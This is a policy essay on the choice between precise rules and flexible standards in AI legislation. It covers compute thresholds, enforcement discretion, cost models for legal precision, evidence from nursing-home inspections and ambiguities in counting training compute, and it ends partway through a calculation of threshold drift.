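# Rules versus Standards in Writing Enforceable Technical AI Legislation

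## Rules, standards and how a statute is enforced

The European Union adopted its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their time, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers all three state laws. Anyone who drafts such a law has to decide how much to spell out in advance and how much to leave to the officials and judges who will apply it. Legal scholars call this the choice between rules and standards, and most of what lawyers know about it comes from fields like road traffic, pollution and banking. AI makes the choice harder because lawmakers who distrust the enforcing agency want precise text, but the technology changes fast enough to make precise text obsolete.

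### Rules and standards

A rule is a legal command whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts, while a standard leaves its content to be worked out by whoever applies it. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, illustrates the difference with the usual example of driving. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, and a driver doing 66 has broken it whatever the conditions. A duty to drive "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard, because a judge or jury must consider the rain, the traffic and the road to decide whether the driver broke it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, not complexity. On that view, a speed limit that varies with the vehicle, the weather and the hour is complicated but still a rule.

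Rules and standards are the ends of a scale, and Korobkin describes how a law can move along it without anyone changing the text. If judges occasionally excuse a driver who was rushing a sick friend to hospital, the speed limit becomes slightly more like a standard, and if they excuse drivers often and unpredictably, it more or less becomes one. A standard can also become more like a rule. A duty on landlords to provide "habitable" apartments starts as a standard, but once courts treat an earlier ruling about an unheated apartment as binding, "no heat" automatically means "not habitable". Laws that list the relevant factors without giving them weights fall between the two.

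A speed limit uses a measurable quantity, speed, as a proxy for what lawmakers care about, which is safe driving. A proxy can cover too much or too little. Winter and Bullock's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* illustrates both failures with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's imaginary ban on vehicles in a park. If the purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the ban is overinclusive, because it also keeps out vehicles that emit none. If the purpose is to stop loud music, the ban is underinclusive, because people can carry speakers in by hand. A standard avoids the problem by naming the purpose directly, but it creates uncertainty and makes disputes more expensive.

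### The four parts of a regulatory statute

It is tempting to call a whole statute "rule-based" or "vague", but few statutes are one thing throughout. Take an invented one:

> A company that trains an AI model using more than 10^26 operations shall take reasonable care to prevent the model from contributing to mass casualties. Within 30 days of releasing the model, the company shall publish a report of its safety tests. The Attorney General may seek a civil penalty, in an amount the court finds appropriate, for any violation.

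This Act has four working parts. The trigger decides who or what the law covers, and the duty is what those covered must do. The proof is how they show compliance, or how someone else checks it. The sanction is what follows a violation and who may impose it. As written, the trigger and the proof are rules, while the duty and the sanction are standards. A drafter could have written each part the other way:

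| Part | As a rule | As a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any model that poses a serious risk to public safety |
| Duty | Run a named test before release, and withhold the model if it scores above a fixed mark | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties |
| Proof | Publish a report on a set form within 30 days | Keep adequate evidence of compliance |
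| Sanction | Pay $1 million for each day of violation | Pay whatever penalty the Attorney General seeks and the court finds appropriate |

That makes sixteen possible statutes, and changing one part can make a large difference. If a statute combines a vague trigger with a precise duty, a company knows exactly which test to run but not whether it has to run it. If the trigger, duty and proof are precise but the Attorney General chooses the sanction, everyone may be able to see that a company broke the law, yet it may go unpunished. Korobkin's point about drift applies here, since a rule that officials enforce rarely or at random has become a standard, however exact its wording.

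The parts of a statute are independent in principle, but some combinations work badly. A penalty of $1 million a day cannot apply automatically to a failure to take "reasonable care", because somebody first has to judge whether the company took it. Automatic sanctions need an obvious trigger, such as the breach of a clear duty or at least the absence of a required piece of proof, like a report.

### Training compute as a proxy

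The number in the Act's trigger is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020 that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that speed, about 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations.

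Lawmakers want to regulate models that could do large-scale harm, but no one can directly measure that potential before a model exists. Training compute has practical advantages as a proxy. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. It has tended to track ability as well, and researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's performance. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26 operations for its reporting duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations.

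Compute is nonetheless an indirect measure of risk, because it stands in for a model's capabilities, which in turn stand in for risk. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" and rejects using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that compute should be a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and generally should not determine which safety measures a developer must take. Of the four parts, compute therefore belongs in the trigger and is poorly suited to the duty.

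Even with a compute threshold, lawyers could honestly disagree about whether a given model crosses 10^26 operations, because there is no standard method of counting them. A recital of the EU AI Act would include the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the large initial training run, partly because later training usually added around 1 per cent, by a 2024 estimate. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a growing focus since then on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

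Other proxies also have gaps. In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies pace themselves using limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

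### From enactment to enforcement

Most bills die in Congress, but the invented Act could also stall after the President signs it. Congress funds agencies through separate spending bills, so it can order an agency to supervise developers and then provide no money for the staff to do it. Congress may also leave important choices open. California's frontier AI law is a year old, but *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, still lists as design choices for the state which companies such policies should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be.

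Next, an agency writes regulations, which bind companies much as the Act does. For most federal regulations, the agency has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, respond to the significant ones and issue a final text, which often takes more than a year. It can also issue guidance, which explains how it reads the law. Guidance is quicker to write, but it does not bind companies and a new administration can withdraw it easily. The law stalls at this stage if the agency never finishes or never starts writing regulations, and how much that matters depends on the drafting. The invented Act takes effect without any regulation, even if companies have to guess what "reasonable care" means. Had Congress instead told developers to "run the tests that the Secretary of Commerce specifies", they would not have to run any under the Act until the Secretary specified some.

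Agency staff then look for violations by reading reports, demanding documents and interviewing employees. If they find one, they may settle, impose a penalty where the statute lets them, or go to court. Many federal agencies must ask the Justice Department to bring their lawsuits, so both must support the case. Enforcement fails if the agency has no engineers who can understand the evidence, if its leaders prefer not to look, or if the Justice Department declines the case. The executive's freedom to choose which violations to pursue is called enforcement discretion. Enforcing state law often takes fewer steps, because the state attorney general can investigate and sue without a separate agency.

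Courts come last but can stop a law at any point after enactment. A company may sue to block a regulation before anyone enforces it, and a judge can suspend the regulation while the case runs. Judges can also strike down the statute itself. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute merely because it is reasonable, though Congress can still expressly leave a question to the agency.

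Montana's speed law set a standard, requiring drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given traffic, brakes, vehicle weight, road surface and other conditions. In March 1996 a patrolman followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles on a dry, nearly empty road and ticketed him for driving at a steady 85 miles per hour. A jury convicted him. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) reversed the conviction and held the speed provision void for vagueness. The patrolman had offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. When the judges asked the state's attorney general how fast a driver in a new car could go on a clear, dry road and be sure of obeying the law, he could not give a number. The legislature had rejected a numerical limit in 1997, but by 1999 the interstate speed limit was 75 miles per hour, according to Deseret News' *Sky no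 longer the limit on Montanabahn*.

Stanko's case is weaker evidence against vague AI laws than it looks, because he faced a criminal charge. American courts generally tolerate more vagueness in civil regulation of businesses, which can hire lawyers and ask the regulator for clarification. An AI statute with criminal penalties would be more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge.

### Distrust and speed

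Lawmakers who distrust the enforcer may fear that officials will lack the staff or the will to act against powerful companies. This fear gives them most reason to set firm rules for proof and sanctions, with public reports that outsiders can check and penalties that do not depend on anyone's willingness to enforce them. Lawmakers may also fear arbitrary enforcement, in which officials pick targets they dislike or stretch the law to cover things the legislature never had in mind. To prevent this, they should define the trigger and the duty precisely. Arbitrary enforcement troubled the Montana judges, who heard that about 190 patrol officers were each applying their own idea of a reasonable speed.

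A legislator may worry both that an agency with power to update a law's scope would apply a statute on extreme risks to mundane chatbots, and that the same agency may lack the knowledge to update the law well. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), written for a California working group on AI policy, describes both worries about state agencies. To prevent overreach, it proposes a clause stating the law's purpose and the limits of future updates, which would make the law more precise without adding a number.

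Rapid technical change weakens the case for precise rules. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into one index, and in data running to late 2025 the best score rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two years before. Precise laws on fast-moving technology have a poor record. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which set detailed rules for digital tape recorders. Its key definition left out music on computer hard drives. Digital tape recorders never caught on, and when the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device, while acknowledging that this reading would "effectively eviscerate" the Act. Standards are less likely to become outdated. Korobkin's example is a duty on manufacturers to install whatever safety devices are worth their cost, which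 stays correct as devices get cheaper, whereas a rule naming the devices does not.

Speed does not determine when to legislate, though. *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma in which acting early risks entrenching policies that do not work and acting late leaves the public exposed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, goes further and rejects the assumption that rapid technical change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. Its argument is against new prescriptive laws in general, so it gives little help to a legislature that has already decided to write one.

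### How specific, and at which level

A legislature does not have to choose one degree of precision for every requirement, because other bodies write requirements too. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) distinguishes three levels: legislation, which the legislature passes; regulation, which an agency issues under that legislation; and voluntary standards, which are technical specifications from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Despite their name, voluntary standards are usually more rule-like than the laws above them. (The paper calls standards in the legal sense "principles".) In the invented Act, the statute could demand reasonable care, a regulation could require a test for help with biological weapons, and a voluntary standard could set out the questions and the scoring.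 Voluntary standards can also carry legal weight. In the EU, a company that follows certain official ones is presumed to comply with the law.

For each requirement, Schuett and colleagues ask what the maximum level of detail should be and then who should supply it. Detail makes sense where people understand the risk and know what behaviour reduces it. It should come from whoever has the expertise, can update it easily, has incentives in line with the law's purpose, and answers to a capable overseer. Legislation is usually slower to change than other kinds of rules, which is a reason to keep numbers out of it.

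"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" (2024) recommended starting with broad principles at every level of regulation, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, with close oversight by regulators and third parties. The regime would become more rule-like as good practices emerged and regulators gained skill. Some duties, such as reporting specified information, could be rules from the start. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles, though its early regulators could draw on military expertise that AI regulators lack.

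The recommendation depends heavily on the regulator. Schuett and colleagues want it to have "considerable flexibility and discretion", and they assume that it is better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions fail. None of their seven assumptions concerns whether the regulator wants to enforce the law, though their question about incentives could cover this. If the regulator is unwilling, the answers to their questions favour putting more of the detail in the statute itself, where the agency cannot drop it but where it is also hardest to update.

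## What a more precise law costs and what it buys

Rules cost more to write than standards but less to follow and apply. The choice between them determines who works out what the law requires and how many times. Kaplow built his 1992 analysis on this point. A legislature that writes a rule does the work once, in advance, by holding hearings, consulting experts and comparing alternatives. If it writes a standard, it avoids most of that expense, but every firm that wants to comply has to pay lawyers and engineers to judge what "reasonable care" means in its own situation. If the matter ends in court, a judge has to answer the same question again.

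### The break-even point

Which is cheaper overall depends mostly on how often the question comes up. Let F be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, s the amount the rule saves each time someone has to apply the law, and n the number of times that happens. The rule is cheaper when

n × s > F, or equivalently n > F / s.

In an example with invented numbers, a legislature is deciding whether to replace a duty to test AI models "adequately" with a detailed testing rule, which would cost 8 units more to write. Each time a developer decides how to test a model, the rule saves 0.3 units in advice costs. One decision in ten leads to a dispute, and the rule makes each dispute 1 unit cheaper to resolve, saving another 0.1 units per decision on average. The total saving is 0.4 units per decision, so the rule recovers its extra cost after 8 / 0.4 = 20 decisions. It produces a net loss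 of 6 units if developers make only five such decisions and a net gain of 72 if they make 200.

In practice, s shrinks as court rulings accumulate and make the standard more like a rule. It could also be much larger than lawyers' fees. If a wrong guess about "adequate" testing delays a very valuable release, s might be 4 instead of 0.4, and the rule would pay for itself after two decisions. Kaplow also expects people to learn the law more often when doing so costs less, so a rule can change what they do as well as what they spend. The change in behavior is a gain only if the rule requires the right thing.

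### When the rule goes out of date

A rule saves money only while it fits what it regulates. If it lasts T years and firms apply it m times a year, then n = m × T, and the rule pays for itself when m × T × s > F. Suppose five AI developers each make two testing decisions a year. At the invented costs above, the rule needs two years to pay for itself. If new kinds of models make its tests useless after one year, it has saved 4 units and cost 8. With five hundred banks each making two decisions a year, a similar rule would pay for itself in about a week. Few regulated firms and fast-changing technology are therefore both reasons to prefer a standard.

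The legislature could replace the stale rule. Over ten years the five developers make 100 decisions, so a rule renewed every year saves 40 units. Ten versions at 8 units each would cost 80. But if every update after the first version costs only 2 units, perhaps because only a number changes, the total is 26, which is less than the rule saves. Fast change is therefore a much stronger argument against rules that are expensive to amend than against those that are cheap to amend.

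Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, give a more general version, in which lawmakers choose any degree of detail d instead of picking one of two options. In slightly simplified notation, they maximise

N × V(d, ω) − F(d) − N × C(d),

where N is how often people apply the law, V its value per application, ω the speed at which it becomes obsolete, F the cost of drafting it and C the cost of applying it once. Lawmakers should add detail until the last bit costs as much to draft as it yields over all N applications. More frequent application raises that yield, so the best law is more detailed. Faster obsolescence lowers it, so the best law is less detailed. If both increase together, the model gives no general answer. Frontier AI is the easy case, because a handful of firms and rapid change point the same way.

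Fon and Parisi's other assumptions are more debatable. One is that specialised courts benefit more from detail than generalist courts do. That would be a further reason for vague AI statutes in the United States, where most federal judges hear every kind of case. But a generalist judge deciding whether a developer's safeguards were "adequate" might well need the detail more than a specialist would.

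Both versions also overrate rules in one respect, because they treat an expired rule as merely useless, whereas real rules stay on the books. A stale testing rule would keep requiring developers to run pointless tests, so each further application would be a loss. *Obsolescence*, a study of commercial contract law by Schwartz and Scott (2021), uses its title word for the persistence of rules that "only solve yesterday's contracting problems". Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, observes that legal scholars use obsolescence to explain why certain rules were reformed, repealed or reinterpreted. Of the three, a judge can only use reinterpretation when the legislature does nothing.

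Lawmakers can also wait to legislate. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* uses a method from finance to value keeping a choice open. Where innovation is fast, a legislature that waits gets more information before it commits. A less precise law keeps more choices open after enactment, so there is less reason to delay it. On this reasoning, Congress could sensibly pass a duty of reasonable care years before it could sensibly pass a list of tests.

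### When nobody pursues violations

The arithmetic so far depends on somebody enforcing the law. Let p be the chance that officials pursue a violation, w the chance that they win if they do, and D the penalty. A firm that cares only about money breaks the law when its gain exceeds p × w × D. Precision mainly raises w, because a clear breach is easier to prove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer gains 3 units by skipping a test, the penalty is 20, and officials win 90 per cent of cases under the rule but 50 per cent under the standard.

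| Chance that officials pursue the violation | Expected penalty, rule | Expected penalty, standard | Which one deters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 5 | Both |
| 25% | 4.5 | 2.5 | Only the rule |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 | Neither |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Precision changes the developer's decision only when the chance of pursuit is between about 17 and 30 per cent. Above that range the standard already deters the developer, and below it neither law does. At 10 per cent, the legislature could still deter the developer by raising the penalty above 33 units for the rule or 60 for the standard. At zero, no penalty would work, however precise the law. The rule is also worth less at zero, because there are no disputes for it to prevent. It saves only the 0.3 units spent on advice, and only for firms that would have tried to comply anyway. The chance of pursuit could realistically be zero in the United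 States, where enforcers have wide discretion.

How a law is drafted may affect whether officials pursue violations. If a company misses a published deadline, journalists and its own employees can see it, and officials who do nothing may have to explain themselves. They don't face that pressure when it is unclear whether a company failed to take reasonable care.

Firms do not always behave like the developer in the table. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, a study of nursing-home regulation, found partial support for the idea that homes comply more when managers think violations will be detected, but no support for the idea that the likelihood or severity of punishment matters. Nursing-home regulators had only a narrow range of sanctions, so a threat to the business of a large AI company might work differently. But if the result carries over, a statute gains more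 from precise reporting and inspection duties, which make violations easier to detect, than from a precise schedule of fines.

### Rules that miss their purpose

The break-even formula leaves out one drawback of precision, which is that a rule sometimes gives the wrong answer. Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains why more careful drafting cannot remove this drawback. Every rule rests on a generalisation, so it will cover some cases it shouldn't or miss some it should, like Hart's ban on vehicles in a park. Letting the park keeper admit any vehicle that seems harmless would fix this, but visitors would then depend on the keeper's judgement instead of a rule. For Schauer, following a rule means following it even where it serves its purpose badly.

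Cass Sunstein's "Problems with Rules" (1995) adds that a precise rule helps people evade the law, because they can do something just as harmful that the rule doesn't quite cover. A developer facing a threshold of 10^26 operations can stop slightly below it, and one that knows the exact questions in a required test can train its model on them. A vague duty is harder to evade because the developer doesn't know exactly what would violate it. Sunstein also warns that rigid rules can hide officials' discretion, since officials who find a result absurd will quietly ignore the rule.

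The most careful account of these trade-offs is Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, which dates from 1983. His main example is the federal rule that nobody could fly a commercial airliner after their sixtieth birthday. He imagines a regulator who wants pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them, and who can write this in three ways:

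- nobody may fly after turning 60;
- nobody may fly who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident";
- nobody may fly whose age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and other measurements match any disqualifying combination in a set of tables.

Diver compares the versions on three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the regulator wants. The age limit is perfectly transparent but grounds many safe pilots. "Unreasonable risk" sounds congruent, but different people will apply it differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use. Mixing the versions does not help much. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 brings the vagueness back, and a list of factors to consider adds little unless the regulator also gives their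 weights.

In AI legislation, a compute threshold closely resembles the age limit, a duty of reasonable care resembles "unreasonable risk", and a long set of capability tests with pass marks resembles the tables.

Diver wants the regulator to add up four drawbacks of each version: lost compliance, wrong results, the work of making the rule, and the work of applying it. The balance differs by subject. Transparent rules suit harmful conduct that is easy to hide, such as unsafe transport of dangerous chemicals, and very large caseloads. He notes that the federal mine safety agency had both the most cases and the most transparent penalty standard of four agencies he had studied. Flexibility is worth more where a wrong classification does great harm, as with the death penalty. In frontier AI, developers could easily hide a failed test, which favours rules, but there are few developers and a mistaken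 prohibition could be expensive, which favours standards.

He therefore calls generalisations about the best degree of precision "inherently suspect". But the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure and commissioned the report behind his article, has generally favoured precision in agency rules. It has urged agencies dealing with securities, immigration, parole and banking to spell out their policies.

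Diver defends vague penalty provisions because the right fine depends on the violator's gain and on how likely officials were to catch the violation, so a fixed sum will be too low in many cases and too high in others. This is sound advice for a legislature that trusts the enforcer. But a legislature that expects officials to ask for trivial fines may reasonably choose a fixed fine, because one that is too low in some cases is still better than a flexible one that officials always set near zero.

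### The nursing-home study

Diver suggested that researchers could measure transparency by giving people the same cases and seeing how often they reach the same answer. Few have tried this with real regulators, partly because agencies fear what lawyers would do with the results. The main exception, which concerns nursing homes, casts doubt on the assumption that precise rules produce consistent decisions.

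In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes, which federal and state governments had negotiated with the industry, unions and consumer groups. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another concerned a "homelike environment". By 1986 American inspectors were checking more than 500 federal requirements, and in most states the state's own rules raised the total above a thousand. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, admit that they were at first embarrassed by the Australian standards and thought inspectors could not possibly apply them consistently.

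Their test covered 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A government team of two or three inspectors and an experienced nurse working for the researchers inspected each home at the same time. The team and the nurse could not discuss the standards with each other during the visit, and each then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". On the homelike environment standard, they gave the same rating in 88 per cent of homes. For the total score, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect consistency, and it rose to 0.96 after they compared notes. Easy cases do not explain this consistency, since the homes in the study met 18 of the 31 standards on average, compared with 23 for homes in general.

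The American studies that Braithwaite and Braithwaite collected found much less agreement between inspectors. When federal inspectors followed state inspectors into 20 Wisconsin homes about a month later, the two teams together cited 437 violations and agreed on 8 per cent of them. In Tennessee, a second team visited 21 homes a day after the first and found twice as many violations, but cited only 25 per cent of the regulations that the first team had cited. The highest American figure was 58 per cent, from 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts that two teams visited together.

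These figures are not directly comparable with 0.93. A coefficient for total scores lets disagreements on single standards cancel out, whereas the American percentages count only violations that both teams cited. Braithwaite and Braithwaite also acknowledge that, with 500 headings, a team has 499 wrong ones under which it could cite a violation. They reasonably answer that a home cited under the wrong heading has still received inconsistent treatment. An early American pilot study is more telling. Two-person teams judged nine Wisconsin homes on just 11 criteria and reached a reliability of 0.78. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the number of criteria matters, and not only the country.

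Braithwaite and Braithwaite also watched 103 inspections in the two countries, and their observations make the numbers more credible. American inspectors could not remember a thousand requirements, so they used their professional training to decide that something was wrong and then looked for a regulation to cite. One told the researchers: "We use 10 percent of them repeatedly." Every additional rule gave inspectors another option, so laws meant to narrow their discretion widened it. Managers also learned to manipulate what inspectors measured. If inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, staff would wheel in sleeping residents. Australian teams, by contrast, could discuss all 31 standards one by one and had to justify each rating to the home's managers.

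Consistent inspections can still be inaccurate, however. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more, a problem that Australian inspectors consistently missed. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept that the Australian system may reliably find only the problems that take little investigation to detect. They also accept that none of the studies is large, that they did not test consistency between Australian states, and that their main conclusion "may simply not be true".

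The effect of having so many requirements probably applies to AI too. An agency that writes hundreds of narrow safety requirements should expect its inspectors to use a few of them and companies to optimise for whatever the inspectors count. But the study compares a few broad requirements with very many narrow ones, so it is not evidence against a statute with one numerical trigger and one report due by a set date.

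The success of the broad standards also depended on conditions that AI regulation lacks. Inspectors were nurses with a shared idea of good care, and 93 per cent of Australian directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. Inspectors could also ask residents whether the food was good, whereas an AI inspector has no one to ask whether a model would have helped to cause a disaster. This is a reason to be wary of Schuett and colleagues' advice to begin with broad principles, though it fits their insistence on building up the regulator's skills quickly.

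Trust matters even more. Braithwaite and Braithwaite think broad standards work where regulators, industry and advocacy groups share some sense of purpose, and lead to "unchecked domination" where they don't. Both countries' inspectors were also trying to do their jobs, so the study provides little evidence about how officials behave when they would prefer not to find anything.

### Why distrustful legislatures write long statutes

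The American rules multiplied because nearly everyone with influence wanted narrower ones. Nursing homes complained that vague standards let inspectors treat similar homes differently. Consumer groups thought nobody could enforce them, and legislators suspected inspectors were using the vagueness as an excuse to do nothing. Each group got its way by splitting one standard into two and later splitting each of those again. None of them was trying to minimise the cost of writing and applying the law, which Kaplow and Diver take to be the lawmaker's aim.

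Political scientists have tested whether distrust has this effect more generally. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) compares Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Congress can write the details in its own committees, which are slow and short of expertise, or leave them to an agency, which knows more but may follow the president's wishes. Epstein and O'Halloran coded 257 major laws passed between 1947 and 1992, measuring the share of each law's provisions that delegated authority to the executive and adjusting for procedural constraints such as deadlines, reporting duties and required hearings. Congress left the executive less discretion under divided government, when the president's party did not control Congress, and delegated more in technically complicated areas.

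John Huber and Charles Shipan's *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002) used a blunter measure, the number of words in a statute. It compared laws on the same subject so that length would reflect detail, looking at Medicaid managed care laws in American states and labour laws in parliamentary democracies. State legislatures at odds with the governor wrote longer statutes if they had the capacity, which the book measured by legislators' pay. A poorly resourced legislature might distrust the governor just as much but still write a short, vague law because it could not produce the detail.

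Length is a poor proxy for precision, since a long statute can contain many vague duties, and the nursing-home inspectors show that more text does not always mean less discretion. Still, the two books together describe Congress's difficulty with AI quite well. Distrust of the executive pushes Congress towards detail, while the complexity of the subject and Congress's shortage of technical staff push it towards delegation. Diver adds that large bodies find it easier to agree on vague words than on numbers. Epstein and O'Halloran's list of constraints offers a partial solution. If Congress cannot specify a good safety test, it can still set a deadline or require a public report or a hearing, which takes much less technical knowledge.

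### The case for general law

Some scholars think Congress should not write an AI statute at all, whether precise or vague. Gregory Dickinson makes this case in *Law Proofing the Future*, which places AI in a long history of new technologies, from the printing press to video games, that people first admired, then feared and then regulated. He thinks the general law of negligence, fraud, contract and defamation already covers most of what AI can do wrong, and that statutes aimed at a particular technology usually work less well than general law.

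Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Dickinson argues that lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, changing information they would need to regulate a developing technology well, so they write answers into law too early. Dickinson also expects capture, meaning that the regulated industry ends up controlling its regulation. Large technology companies care a great deal about the details of a technology statute and the public does not, so the companies will shape it and then use it against smaller rivals. Finally, Dickinson expects outdated rules to stay in place, because federal rulemaking has become so slow and so open to legal challenge that agencies avoid it and issue informal guidance instead.

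Lawmakers' ignorance is a strong argument against a statute that tells developers how to make models safe, but a much weaker one against a statute that requires them to publish test results or report serious incidents. A reporting duty requires little foresight and supplies some of the information that Dickinson says lawmakers lack. It would also help people suing AI developers for negligence under general law, since they need evidence of what the developer knew.

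Capture is a real danger, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly support Dickinson, arguing that detailed rules favour large companies, which can afford lawyers to find the gaps and are involved often enough to influence how the rules develop. But vague law can be captured too. If Congress leaves "reasonable care" undefined, the companies with the best lawyers will have the most say in what it means, through agency meetings and settlements that attract less attention than a vote in Congress.

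Dickinson also conflates whether a statute is specific to one technology with whether it is precise. A statute can be specific to one technology and still vague. One of his case studies is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" but never defines the phrase. Much of the trouble with that law comes from this vagueness. The invented Act in the previous section also combines an AI-specific trigger with a duty of reasonable care taken from general law.

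Scholars disagree about how well judges keep general law up to date. Dickinson quotes the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who thinks that contract law can keep up with even the fastest innovation as long as legislatures do not clutter it. In Schwartz and Scott's account, judges made efficient contract rules and updated them as commerce changed, but the rules were few and the process was slow, which is why other bodies began to enact commercial statutes in the twentieth century.

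For frontier AI the process would probably be even slower, because a handful of developers will produce few cases. Courts also award damages only after someone has been hurt. A company can't pay damages beyond its assets, so negligence law gives it too little reason to prevent disasters large enough to bankrupt it. General law does offer an advantage to people who distrust the executive, because a private plaintiff can sue for negligence without any agency's permission. But that argument supports letting private parties enforce an AI statute at least as much as it supports having no statute.

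## How numerical thresholds for AI models and chips go out of date

The models above and below a fixed compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, change quickly, and in the terms of the break-even formula a threshold may last only a year or two. The dispute over which operations to count also matters more now that developers do more of their training after the initial run.

### What the count includes

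SB 53, California's frontier AI law, covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to the law firm Orrick's guide to the statute, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

Nobody disputes that pretraining, the original run in which a model learns to predict text, counts toward the threshold, and the computation it uses is easy to estimate. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and trains on 50 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold.

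Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns from every attempt, the count is 6 without generation and 8 with it. If the model learns from only one attempt in ten, the count is 6 without generation and 26 with it, because all ten attempts have to be generated. California's wording names reinforcement learning, but a company could still argue that only the learning step counts.

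A model can also cross a compute threshold after its release if someone modifies it. A developer might release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then resume pretraining, adding another 2 × 10^25. California's wording covers the improved version. The wording is less clear about a start-up that takes someone else's open model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it with 10^22. If the start-up has to count the original training run, its model is above the threshold even though the start-up contributed about a twenty-thousandth of the compute. The European Commission tried to avoid this result in its 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, under which a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

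Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another, and distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Neither appears in California's list. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model above gets 10 trillion of its 50 trillion training tokens from a much larger model, which uses 2.5 trillion parameters per token. Generating those tokens takes 2 × (2.5 × 10^12) × 10^13 = 5 × 10^25 operations. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU's approach, which counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, but stays at 6 × 10^25 if California's list excludes it. The version of New York's frontier AI bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

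Even "operation" is ambiguous, because chips can work on numbers stored in 16 bits or in 8, which is less precise but faster. In a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov puts the speed difference at 4.4 times for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 can therefore perform several times as many operations for the same money, but the model won't improve nearly as much. SB 53 doesn't adjust for this.

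A count of training compute leaves out the compute a model uses when people run it. Yet the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* found that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ in what they can do, depending on how much their users spend on running them.

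### Two years of drift

Suppose Congress chooses 10^26 because, on the day it votes, a model needs about that much training to acquire some dangerous ability. Researchers then find better training methods, and the requirement falls. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the compute needed after t years is

C(t) = 10^26 / g^t.

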